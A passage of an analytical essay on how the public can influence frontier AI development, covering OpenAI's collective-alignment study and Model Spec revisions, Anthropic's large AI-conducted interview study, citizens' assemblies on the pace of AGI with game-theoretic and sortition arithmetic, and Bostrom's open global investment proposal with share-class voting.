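| More political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted, because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale | Forbids it, and neither users nor outside developers can override the rule |
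| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred for more research and product work | Forbids it outside contexts such as art and science, but describes OpenAI as "exploring" how to allow it |

The adopted change therefore reached the Spec quickly, in the same words that OwnYourAI reported. In its *Model Release Notes* for September 12, 2025, 16 days after publishing the study, OpenAI credited "several other improvements" to the collective alignment process but did not list them. One may be an example in the October Spec that allows a model to write a paragraph condemning conversion therapy for gay and transgender people, since criticism of pseudoscience was among the areas of disagreement.

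The old wording already allowed general political persuasion, and the new wording only clarified that this includes a speech for a named candidate. Both proposals that OpenAI set aside would have required its models to do something new. On this evidence, the public could help OpenAI state its policy more clearly, but did not get it to change a policy it wanted to keep.

OpenAI nevertheless had a good reason to refuse tailored political content. The Spec describes a 41-year-old father who plans to vote for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The model may give him general arguments for the other candidate and information relevant to his interests, but it may not tailor its persuasion to him. Otherwise, anyone could get personalised propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A participant who ranks four answers to this one father will naturally prefer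 a helpful one, because the danger appears only when thousands of people send similar requests. Next time, OpenAI could explain that danger to participants before they rank the answers and see whether they still want the rule relaxed.

OpenAI had already heard the request for erotica. According to the Spec, many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after its first version came out in May 2024. Those requests came only from people who chose to send them, so the study was useful in adding evidence that other people also supported the idea.

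OpenAI acknowledged the study's limits. It had chosen the requests itself, which shaped the feedback. The sample was small compared with the world's population, and the English requirement biased it further. Participants judged each behaviour in isolation, so they could support erotica without having to weigh it against children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. OpenAI also averaged over disagreements among participants, which it hopes to study later.

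OpenAI also never went back to ask participants whether the proposed wording was what they had meant. This would have been among the easiest to fix of the limits OpenAI lists. Hundreds of the same people returned for the follow-up study described below, and OpenAI could have shown them the old and new wording in a few minutes.

OpenAI also worries that a process with many automated parts may not seem legitimate because people find it hard to follow. Models wrote the answers, interpreted the Spec, proposed some of the changes, and judged whether participants' explanations supported others. Landemore has a related worry about using AI to summarise public opinion. The Economist compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. If the ranker is unusually secular or individualist, for example,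 it may interpret an ambiguous rule accordingly and report agreement or disagreement that isn't there.

### When participants disagree

Hitzig and colleagues went back to the criteria that the same participants had rated and written. After removing unusable entries, they had 986 requests and around 15,000 criteria. One criterion, paraphrased, was that the answer should give examples of countries that have tried a basic income. Participants had rated each criterion from −10 to 10, with negative numbers for things a good answer should avoid.

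The full collection keeps criteria that contradict one another. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with up to four criteria per request, chosen for high ratings and compatibility. They acknowledge that this version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among the participants.

In one request, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", without saying what those beliefs are. One of the four criteria in the shorter version requires the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally and socially legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would agree, but conservative religious families, who make up a large part of the world's population, would not. Another criterion requires a neutral tone without personal opinions, which is hard to maintain while taking a side on the moral question.

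Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original study. For each of 140 requests, participants ranked three versions of the answer that the original group had liked best. They preferred the answer in a pair that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers averaged the participants' rankings, the criteria predicted the order of about 75% of pairs. The criteria therefore describe the group's average taste better than any one member's, as one would expect when people disagree.

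Models in the GPT-5 family typically met at least two of the four criteria in the shorter version. An internal version that complies more readily with harmful requests scored lowest. Hitzig and colleagues present these scores as a diagnosis rather than a target, because a model with a perfect score would also have picked up the quirks of a fairly small group. This use of public input is modest, but it lets outsiders see which criteria a model fails and argue about whether it should meet them.

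### Who revises the document

Between consultations, OpenAI's employees revise the Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment or propose a change, and a group of managers and specialists from across the company approves the final text. Dozens of employees have written parts of it. These employees usually describe behaviour that OpenAI expects its models to reach within about three months, so the Spec covers both planned and current behaviour.

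The four regular reasons for an update are public feedback, problems that staff notice, changes in safety policy, and new products or abilities. OpenAI attributes many changes since 2024 to public feedback, including feedback forms and published criticism as well as organised consultation.

OpenAI's release notes suggest that organised consultation has played a small part so far. They describe four updates to the Spec between the study and August 2026, and OpenAI credits the collective alignment process only for the first. The next three dealt mainly with mental health and emotional reliance on chatbots, rules for users under 18, and false premises in users' questions. Public feedback may have influenced these updates too, but the notes are only summaries, and outsiders cannot use them to trace a change back to the people who asked for it.

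The Spec's structure also limits what the public can influence, because its rules are ranked and OpenAI is more reluctant to change the higher-ranking ones. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Guidelines on matters such as tone rank lowest, and a user can override them just by making a request in a different style. The public therefore has most influence over settings that individual users can already change for themselves. Those settings still matter, since most people never change them, but people who object to a root rule have more need of a say in it because they can't override it.

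### Anthropic's 81,000 interviews

Anthropic carried out by far the largest of these exercises in December 2025 and published the results in March 2026. It invited people who used its Claude models to talk to an AI interviewer, and 80,508 did so within a week, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. They came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* calls this probably the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever conducted.

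The interviewer is a version of Claude that asks follow-up questions in the participant's own language. According to Anthropic, the software then looks for common themes and picks out quotations, and researchers check and interpret its findings. Anthropic had first tried the tool on 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists.

The interviewer asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had delivered what they wanted, and what scared them. Open questions can turn up hopes and worries that a survey designer might not think to list. One American freelancer, for instance, told the interviewer that Claude had led to a correct diagnosis after more than nine years of wrong ones.

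But everyone interviewed was a Claude user and had chosen to take part. People who refuse to use AI, cannot afford it, or have lost work to it were much less likely to be included. Interviewing another million users would not have corrected this, because they would have come from the same group.

Anthropic described the interviewer's purpose as research into its users' needs and the effects of AI on society and the economy, and did not present the interviews as a way to write Claude's rules. In January 2026, a month after the interviews and two months before it published the results, Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with input from Claude and a handful of outside experts, but no input from the tens of millions of people who use the model. Anthropic had shown in 2023 that it could train a model on a constitution written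 by the public, and Landemore argues that it now lacks the will to do so.

Anthropic might reply that it could not have worked out what to write from the interviews. A person's wish for more time with the family is important, but it doesn't settle what Claude should do when a user and a business customer give it conflicting instructions. That would be a fair defence of not using the interviews in this way, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't show the draft constitution to some of the same people, since it had a tool that could interview 80,000 of them in a week.

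Anthropic has since surveyed the American public as well as its own users. It reported that only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Answers to most questions differed little by party, region or education. People wanted AI's benefits, feared the disruption, and wanted AI companies to be accountable. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the 15% figure, but such low trust also reflects badly on the way it wrote its constitution.

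### The forum on AI agents

AI companies have also begun to consult the public together. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab convened a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip or buying groceries. According to Stanford University's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal were the first companies to join, and the Collective Intelligence Project advised the forum. DoorDash and Microsoft joined later.

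The forum took place in November 2025 with a representative sample of 503 people from India and the United States. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Rob Sherman, who leads AI policy at Meta, welcomed the forum's help in "developing products that are responsive to public opinion". None of the companies has publicly said that the forum led to a particular product change.

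A joint forum has two advantages over a company's own survey. Stanford organises the discussion, so no one company controls the process, and each company would find it harder to hide an unwelcome result that its competitors have also received. But the companies that Stanford and Meta named do not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the main frontier developers. In comments published by Stanford University, Alice Siu of the Stanford lab announced another forum for later in 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics.

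### How to behave, but not whether to build

Almost all of these exercises asked the public how AI products should behave or what they should be useful for. Meta asked about harassment, transparency and data. Anthropic's 2023 experiment collected principles for a chatbot, and OpenAI's study had people rank a chatbot's answers. The Stanford forum assumed that companies would build agents and asked how people should use them.

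The remaining cases came closer to asking whether to build AGI, or how fast. OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project planned an early pilot on AI's risks, which bear on whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic's interviewer asked people what scared them, and some may well have answered that AI was developing too fast. But neither exercise included a choice between speeds of development. In a survey, Anthropic asked Americans whether they trusted AI companies to make the decisions, but did not ask them to make any themselves.

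The simplest explanation is that behaviour is easier to ask about than the pace of development. Anyone can read two chatbot answers and prefer one, but a sensible opinion on pace requires some view of the risks, the benefits and the competition. A company can also reverse a change to its behaviour document a month later, whereas it can't recover the lead it loses by pausing for a year.

A less charitable explanation is that companies ask only questions whose answers they can act on without threatening their business. If the public had voted for fewer emojis, or even for erotica, OpenAI could have complied without changing much as a company. A vote against training the next model would have threatened the investment it depends on. OpenAI's handling of tailored political content suggests it might reject such a vote, since it declined to follow participants on that far smaller matter when it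 thought the risks were too great.

Both explanations are probably true, and there is also a respectable argument that companies should not be the ones asking. If OpenAI held a vote on whether to continue and announced that the public had said yes, few of its critics would believe the result. Landemore would still begin with the companies, arguing that no government can reach as many people as a chatbot with a billion monthly users. The consultation Landemore proposes would ask people what they want AI to do for them, "if anything", what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. Those questions go well beyond anything the companies have asked, and they let people answer that they don't want AGI.

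Even a company that asked about pace in good faith could promise to slow only its own work. If its users voted for a two-year pause, its competitors would carry on, and the users might end up with an AGI built by a company that had never consulted them. To be effective, a public decision on pace would have to bind all the leading developers, and no single developer can do that.

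## Could citizens' assemblies set the pace of AGI development?

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed a new citizens' assembly to decide the pace of frontier AI development. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both frontier developers and national governments.

Landemore and Tang's essay appeared eleven days after Amodei called for slower gains in capability. Altman had agreed within hours, Elon Musk had written "Dario is right", and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to back an international slowdown. Landemore and Tang still expect the race to continue, because neither the US nor the Chinese government wants to slow down first.

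### A stag hunt in two layers

They describe a race among American developers inside a larger race between the United States and China. When someone proposes binding rules, developers and officials answer that China would win, which is their best excuse for continuing the domestic race.

Landemore and Tang think a race to build AGI is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often treat it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting whatever the other does, so only an authority above both could stop the race. In a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, so hunters leave only when they stop trusting the others to stay.

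The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how much trust this takes. It gives the value of each outcome to Washington, and Beijing faces the same choice.

| | Beijing paces | Beijing races |
|---|---|---|
| Washington paces | 4 | 0 |
| Washington races | 3 | 3 |

If Washington thinks Beijing will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3 for certain. Washington should therefore pace only if 4*p* > 3, which means it must be more than 75% sure that Beijing will pace. At 70% it should race, even though it would prefer both sides to pace. Beijing, reasoning the same way, would race too, and each side would see the other's racing as proof that it had chosen correctly.

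The 75% threshold depends on the payoffs. If a delay is so short that a side pacing alone still gets 2, 50% confidence is enough, which is an argument for starting with brief delays like Anthropic's six weeks. The threshold also falls to 50% if a side pacing alone still gets 0 but racing is dangerous enough that each side gets only 1 when both race.

It rises with the number of players. A developer with five rivals, each independently 95% likely to pace, can be only 77% sure that all five will. With a sixth rival, the figure drops to 74%, and the developer should race.

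No amount of confidence helps if a lead is valuable enough. If the payoff from racing against a rival that paces is 5, racing is better at every value of *p*, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. President Trump seems to see it this way. He told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Landemore and Tang answer that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader, and is therefore worth less than a shared slowdown. That may well be true, but verification would help only once both governments believed it.

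### Inspectors and a credible witness

A stag hunt needs assurance rather than force, and Landemore and Tang say that assurance consists of verification and a witness whom every side finds credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to provide for verification by promising independent evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. These evaluators could report whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace. But the companies engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, so rival companies, and especially rival governments, have little reason to believe their reports.

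The value of an inspector's report depends heavily on who its readers think controls the inspector. Suppose Washington is 60% sure that Beijing is pacing, and an inspector then reports that it is. A good inspector would report this 95% of the time if Beijing were pacing and 20% of the time if it were racing. After the report, Washington should be about 88% sure, which is enough for it to pace too. Now suppose Washington suspects that Beijing controls the inspector, and that the inspector would therefore clear a racing country 90% of the time instead of 20%. The same report raises Washington's confidence only to 61%, so it should race.

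An assembly could help with this second problem. A nurse from Lima who got her seat by lottery has no shares in OpenAI and no career in the Chinese government. If several hundred people like her set the thresholds, questioned the inspectors and published their conclusions, each government would find it harder to dismiss the result as its rival's propaganda. The assembly couldn't inspect a data centre itself, though, and its members would depend on specialists for nearly all the facts.

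Governments may not need this kind of witness. The United States and the Soviet Union checked their early arms treaties mainly with their own satellites, and later with their own inspectors, and neither asked a panel of citizens to vouch for the other. Software is much harder to monitor by satellite than missile silos, so outside help may be more useful for AI, but a professional inspectorate with staff from many countries could also provide it.

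*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a plan that needs no public assembly. Wagman formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body on money laundering. Under the plan, the two countries would agree on warning signs rather than a general speed limit. Examples include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research on its own, or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified steps in development would slow or stop. Because perfect verification is impossible, the plan aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and the penalties heavy enough, that each country does better by complying. In the example above, a penalty that cut the value of racing against a pacing rival from 3 to 2 would lower the required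 confidence from 75% to 60%.

An assembly could still play a part in such a plan, because someone has to decide how much danger justifies slowing development. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that assemblies set limits in advance for officials who may have to act quickly, and review afterwards whether those officials acted legitimately. It argues that assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, expertise and access to hazardous information. This division seems more workable than asking an assembly to certify what is happening at a laboratory in Hangzhou.

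### If Washington or Beijing ignored it

When Landemore and Tang proposed a witness, neither the American nor the Chinese government was looking for one. A week earlier, Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that both leaders seemed uninterested in slowing down. Trump had written that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. China's Foreign Ministry had called the American debate "fear-mongering", and Forlini notes that the calls for a slowdown looked like an American attempt to stay ahead to people in China.

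The two presidents met that same week and agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This channel could build some confidence without involving the public. By November their positions had diverged again, as shown by the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Suppose a global assembly votes for slower development and Beijing ignores it. Inspectors get no access to Chinese laboratories, so Washington learns nothing about the work there. The vote shows what a sample of humanity wants, but *p* is Washington's belief about what Beijing will do, and the vote alone gives it no reason to raise *p*. Washington might even lower *p* if it took Beijing's refusal as a sign that Beijing had something to hide. An assembly that only one side recognised could therefore make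 pacing less likely.

If Washington ignored the assembly, the assembly might still affect the race among American developers. Their leaders say they want to slow down together, and each might accept a standard more readily if no competitor had written it. Voters could also ask candidates why they rejected the assembly's standard. But competition with China would still give the developers a reason to continue, which is why Landemore and Tang want to end the international race.

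Independence from governments also makes it harder to recruit members. If seats followed population, about 17% would go to people in China and 4% to Americans. Organisers could hardly invite random Chinese residents without the Chinese government's permission, and if it agreed, US officials would wonder how freely those members could speak. The Chinese government would also be suspicious, because Tang is now Taiwan's cyber ambassador and China claims Taiwan as its territory.

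### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore and Tang had long favoured choosing citizens by lottery. With Andrew Sorota, they argued for it in a 2023 article about the AI revolution, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. But a worldwide round of assemblies takes years to organise, and Landemore is not confident that there is enough time. In August 2026, a month before the essay on pace, Landemore therefore proposed a faster process with three tiers, each of which could correct the one before.

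The first tier is the mass consultation that Landemore wants AI companies to run through their chatbots. Models would combine the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months. The results could be reported by region as well as globally. Landemore expects, for example, people in Western countries to put more weight on individual privacy and precaution, and people in Africa and India to put more on economic development and control over their own data.

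In the second tier, people would test the draft in live online discussions run by AI facilitators, and could replace parts of it. The third tier would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. Their results would go to a final global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. If AI advanced too fast for the later tiers, the world would at least have the first tier's draft.

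Landemore admits that a draft based on chatbot users would have limited legitimacy, but points out that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations built on them and corrected this. The comparison is partly fair, but those corrections took a century or more, and the plan was proposed because there may not be much time.

The models that summarise the answers would also add their own biases. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of their disagreements for people to check. She acknowledges, however, that a few companies would still control all of the models. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI, so a government that doubted the draft might have no good way to audit it.

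This plan is in some tension with the September proposal. The assembly on pace is supposed to be independent of the developers, but the first tier would run on their models and reach people through their products. Landemore regards the United Nations as the natural convener of the final assembly and as a safeguard against the companies ending up owning the process. But its member governments run the UN, and the assembly is meant to be independent of them too. It probably can't be completely independent of both companies and governments, since someone has to fund it.

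The finished constitution would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. Under the plan, countries that refused to take part would be excluded from joint safety research, lose diplomatic credibility, and have worse access to chips and computing power. These penalties would put pressure on most countries, but they would be weakest against the United States and China, whose cooperation matters most. They would have very little effect on the United States because its companies design the most advanced AI chips, and China already lives with American restrictions on those chips.

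Governments themselves adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and the binding treaties based on it came into force only in 1976. A norm on the pace of AGI that took 28 years to become law would almost certainly come too late.

### Filling the seats by lottery

The third tier and the assembly on pace both depend on sortition. Organisers usually begin by sending invitations to random addresses or telephone numbers. Most recipients ignore them. Those who accept join a pool of volunteers and fill in a short form, typically giving their age, sex, education and home area. The organisers then draw the members from this pool, subject to quotas.

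Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of a seat. Suppose an assembly needs 20 members with a university degree and 20 without, and the pool contains 800 graduates and 200 non-graduates. Each graduate has a 2.5% chance of a seat, and each non-graduate has 10%. With half a dozen quotas, the effect is harder to predict, and a simple procedure that fills seats one at a time can give someone with an unusual combination of traits almost no chance.

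In 2021 the computer scientists Bailey Flanigan, Paul Gölz and colleagues published an algorithm that reduces this unfairness. It searches for many panels that each satisfy every quota. It then sets the probability of drawing each panel so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of selection has as high a chance as possible, then does the same for the next lowest, and so on. A lottery with these probabilities picks the panel. This makes volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas permit, but no algorithm can select people who didn't volunteer.

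A faction that cares intensely about AI can be over-represented in a randomly selected assembly if its members accept invitations more often than other people do. Suppose the faction makes up 1% of the population and organisers send out 100,000 invitations. About 1,000 go to the faction, and half of its invited members accept, as do 5% of the other 99,000 people. The pool then contains 500 faction members and 4,950 others. The faction makes up 9% of the pool, so a simple lottery would give it about nine seats in an assembly of 100 instead of one. This weakens a common argument for sortition, which is that it protects an assembly from capture. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, for instance, claims that random selection "shields against capture" and proposes parallel juries to oversee AGI.

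Nine members can't outvote the other 91, but they could decide a close vote. If the assembly split at random into ten tables of ten for discussion, about six tables would have at least one member of the faction, who would probably be better prepared than anyone else there.

Still, the lottery greatly limits the faction's share of the seats. Even if every invited member accepted, the faction would get only about 17%, because nobody can join the pool without an invitation. In an open consultation, where anyone can respond, the same faction would supply more than four fifths of the responses if half its members took part and only 0.1% of everyone else did.

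Quotas for age or education would not correct the nine seats, since the faction may include people of every age and level of education. The organisers would need a quota for opinion. They could ask volunteers whether AI is developing too fast and select members so that their answers match a survey of the whole population, but choosing the survey would be difficult. Hendrix found that in five American polls from 2026, each with a differently worded question, the share of people who said AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. An assembly of 100 Americans might therefore start with 55 such people or 77, depending on which poll the organisers used. Members of a disciplined faction could also lie about their opinions.

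Tang pointed out another limit in a conversation with OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba, published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Even with a global sample of 10,000 people, almost everyone would never receive an invitation. Each person would have roughly one chance in 800,000 of a seat, and very few would know a member. In a small town, people can ask a neighbour on the panel why it decided as it did, but a global assembly would have to earn the same trust from strangers.

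### Who informs the members

People chosen by lottery mostly know little about AI, and what they learn over the next few weeks may matter more than what they thought beforehand. This gives whoever writes the briefings a great deal of influence. Members will tend to ask how quickly development can slow if the first speaker describes a laboratory losing control of a model, but whether the country can safely slow at all if the first speaker describes China's military.

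Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 Americans who would serve two-year terms after three months of training. Experts in government and industry would compile the training materials, probably with a central role for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The council would then select three AI constitutions from a pool that included the developers' own, rather than write one. This arrangement could easily go wrong if the council were deciding the pace of AGI development, because industry experts would be helping to teach the people who decide whether to slow the industry down.

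Organisers commonly try to prevent this by appointing an advisory board from opposing camps to agree on the materials, and by letting members call witnesses. For AI, the camps disagree even about which facts are relevant, so a briefing that satisfied all of them might be thin. It would be better to convene two panels on the same question and have a different team brief each. Comparing their conclusions would show how much the briefings had influenced the panels, and if the conclusions were similar, critics could no longer say that the briefing had decided the matter.

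Facilitators also influence the result, though less visibly. They stop confident members from dominating and draw out quiet ones, which most people would welcome. They often write the summaries too, and a point they leave out may never reach the rest of the assembly. AI facilitators, as in Landemore's second tier, would treat thousands of groups more consistently than human ones could. But any bias they had would affect all the groups in the same direction, whereas the biases of many human facilitators would partly cancel out.

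### What happened to the recommendations

Ordinary people have handled complicated subjects in many assemblies. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* reports that about 2,000 randomly selected Europeans have sat on ten panels for the European Union's institutions, working across many languages. The record of acting on assemblies' recommendations is much more mixed.

Small local assemblies have the easiest task. In Snohomish County, north of Seattle, a civic assembly of 40 residents approved 35 recommendations. Forty people can get to know each other and argue over the wording of every proposal, but they are too few to give a precise measure of public opinion.

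In 2026, Engaged California, the state's programme for public deliberation, took input from anyone who wanted to give it and then held a lottery for seats among the participants. This gives everyone a chance to speak, and the people who win seats have already shown some commitment. But the lottery reproduces any imbalance in the pool. If a faction made up 30% of the people who came forward, it could expect about 30% of the seats, without the limit that random invitations would impose.

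The best result comes from Taiwan, where scammers were impersonating Nvidia's Jensen Huang in AI-generated advertisements. By Tang's own account, 200,000 random telephone numbers received a text message asking what should be done. Thousands volunteered, and a lottery chose 447 of them to match the country's demographics. They deliberated in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. About 85% of the members agreed that the government should label unsigned advertisements as probable scams, make platforms pay for victims' losses, and slow down services that refused to comply. Parliament passed a law with support from several parties, and by 2025 impersonation advertisements had fallen by 94%.

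Tang ran the ministry responsible, so this is an insider's account, and other measures against fraud may have contributed to the fall. The case does show that proposals from a group chosen by lottery can become law when the government wants an answer. However, almost nobody supported the scams, and Taiwan could regulate the platforms on its own territory, whereas the pace of AGI development has powerful defenders and no single government controls it.

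France provides a closer comparison because its assembly threatened the interests of people with money and influence. President Emmanuel Macron set up the Citizens' Convention on Climate after the yellow-vest protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 randomly selected people worked out how to cut the country's emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a socially fair way. They produced 149 proposals, which Macron had promised to submit "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the relevant regulator.

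Macron rejected three of the proposals almost immediately: a lower speed limit on motorways, a tax on dividends, and a change to the preamble of the constitution. The government and parliament then weakened many of the others. For example, the members had wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law parliament passed in 2021 set the limit at two and a half. A promised referendum on the environment never took place because the two houses could not agree on the text. When the members met again to judge the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

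The convention still influenced the law, which contained many measures its members had proposed. But Macron's promise wasn't binding. He had offered something close to level 2 on Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels scale but delivered level 1, at which an assembly only advises. A vote to delay a frontier model would cost some of the world's richest companies far more than the flight ban cost the airlines, so the pressure to weaken it would be greater.

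Ireland avoided some of this by taking the question to the voters. Its Citizens' Assembly recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion. The constitution required a referendum on the change, and in 2018 voters approved it by about two to one. Politicians could hardly ignore that result. There is no world electorate to give a global assembly the same backing.

An assembly also disbands. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on such temporary groups, and recommends studying the enduring publics that shape how people act together. The 150 members of France's climate convention could do little more than give the government a low mark. Unions, parties and campaign groups are still there when a government breaks its promise, and can mobilise voters against it at the next election. An assembly on the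 pace of AGI development would need such groups as allies, though they would have their own aims.

Organisers have shown that they can recruit a global assembly, but not yet that governments will listen to one. For the 2021 Global Assembly on the climate crisis, organisers drew 100 locations at random, weighted by population. Local organisations recruited several candidates in each, and a second lottery with quotas chose 100 members. The quotas covered attitudes to climate change, and an assembly on AI would need a similar correction for attitudes to AI. The members deliberated online for several weeks and addressed a declaration to that year's UN climate summit, where nobody was obliged to act on it.

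A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly followed in September 2024, with support from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, none of which has a leading frontier AI developer. Patel and Wilson (2025) report in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that its first subject was again the climate, but they think such an institution could also deliberate on AI.

The UN is the most likely official opening for citizens' assemblies on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). A coalition called the Citizens' Track on AI wants to put community assemblies and global deliberation at the centre of this work. Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The coalition launched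 a white paper in July 2026, held events in Geneva, and at the end of the month published practical steps for including citizens in the next Dialogue.

In September it held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit that communities could use to run their own assemblies. Local assemblies are a sensible place to start and could later feed into a global one, much as in Landemore's third tier. But the Dialogue exists to build agreement among governments. It has no power over the pace of development and can only advise Washington and Beijing. Even if the Citizens' Track got everything it asked for, its members would only be advising the Dialogue.

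## Can people steer AGI by contributing money or computing power?

Most citizens' assemblies have depended on politicians to act on their advice. Shareholders are in a stronger position in principle, because their shares carry votes that courts enforce. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes spreading control of AGI by having companies build it and letting people anywhere in the world buy shares in them.

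### Open global investment

In the fullest version of the model, individuals, pension funds and governments around the world buy shares in a listed AGI company, probably an American one. Even rivals of the United States may invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The company has stricter internal oversight than an ordinary corporation. Its home government sets the rules and can block a product, or halt development until the company meets safety standards. The model works with one AGI company or several, and Bostrom does not choose between the two options.

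Foreigners would be foolish to invest if the US government could seize the company as soon as it became immensely valuable. Bostrom suggests guarding against this with pledges and treaties against expropriation, and by putting some of the data centres abroad. Another safeguard is to give several countries a cryptographic key each and have the data centres run only while they keep receiving enough signed messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold theirs to shut the data centres down. This would give foreign governments a real veto, but through their keys rather than their shares.

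Bostrom prefers this model for three reasons. Property law is old and well tested, so it may survive the strain of AGI better than a new institution would. Wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries a personal interest in protecting the company, and a share of the profits would give rivals less reason to race against it or sabotage it. The model is also close to how companies already develop AI, so it could start quickly. He concedes that the chance to buy shares would not persuade China to give up its own projects today, but thinks it might make them a little less urgent.

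### The comparison with nationalisation

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to dispute the common expectation that a government project would be fairer than a company. The coefficient measures inequality, and is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. If a fraction *p* of the population owns everything in equal parts and the rest own nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project they all owned equally would have a coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92, which is still very unequal but slightly less so.

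This argument is reasonable for profits, and taxes on the company and its shareholders would spread the gains further. It is much weaker for influence. The estimate covers shares in all companies, and the owners of an AGI company could be a narrower group. More importantly, influence can't be divided among shareholders the way profits can, because a vote has a winning side and a losing side.

One way to measure how concentrated control is is to count the people needed to win a vote. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth and probably more than half of its shares. If every share had one vote, fewer than 60 million rich adults could outvote everyone else on Earth. In a nationalised project that American adults controlled equally, a majority would take about 135 million people. By this measure, control of the nationalised project would be less concentrated, although everyone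 in the majority would be American.

As Bostrom points out, it is generous to assume that Americans would have equal control. Harry Truman was vice president during the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, but did not learn of it until he became president. But it is also generous to assume that equal shares would carry equal votes.

### When one share outvotes 999

Bostrom allows for several classes of share, which all earn profits but carry different numbers of votes, for example 1, 10 and 1,000 per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the other two classes might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI. Founders could receive 1,000-vote shares.

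Suppose a company has 999 ordinary shares with one vote each and one founder share with 1,000 votes. The founder owns 0.1% of the company but has 1,000 of the 1,999 votes, or 50.03%. If 999 people in a hundred countries each hold one of the other shares, profits are split equally, with a Gini coefficient of 0. The founder still wins every vote, even if all 999 other shareholders are opposed.

If special shares carry *k* votes each and ordinary shares carry one, the special shareholders have a majority of the votes once they own more than 1/(*k* + 1) of all the shares. At 10 votes per share they need about 9.1% of the company, and at 1,000 votes just under 0.1%.

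Bostrom thinks that both votes and profits should ideally be widely distributed. But he also expects founders to worry about losing control if they go public, and suggests special share classes to reassure them. Those share classes could leave the people who buy shares with no influence.

### What outside shareholders can decide in late 2026

Anthropic's stock market flotation is the best test so far of whether people can steer AGI by contributing money. It valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that investors had bought 1.127 billion ordinary shares for $93.5 billion, including the extra shares sold when the banks took up their option.

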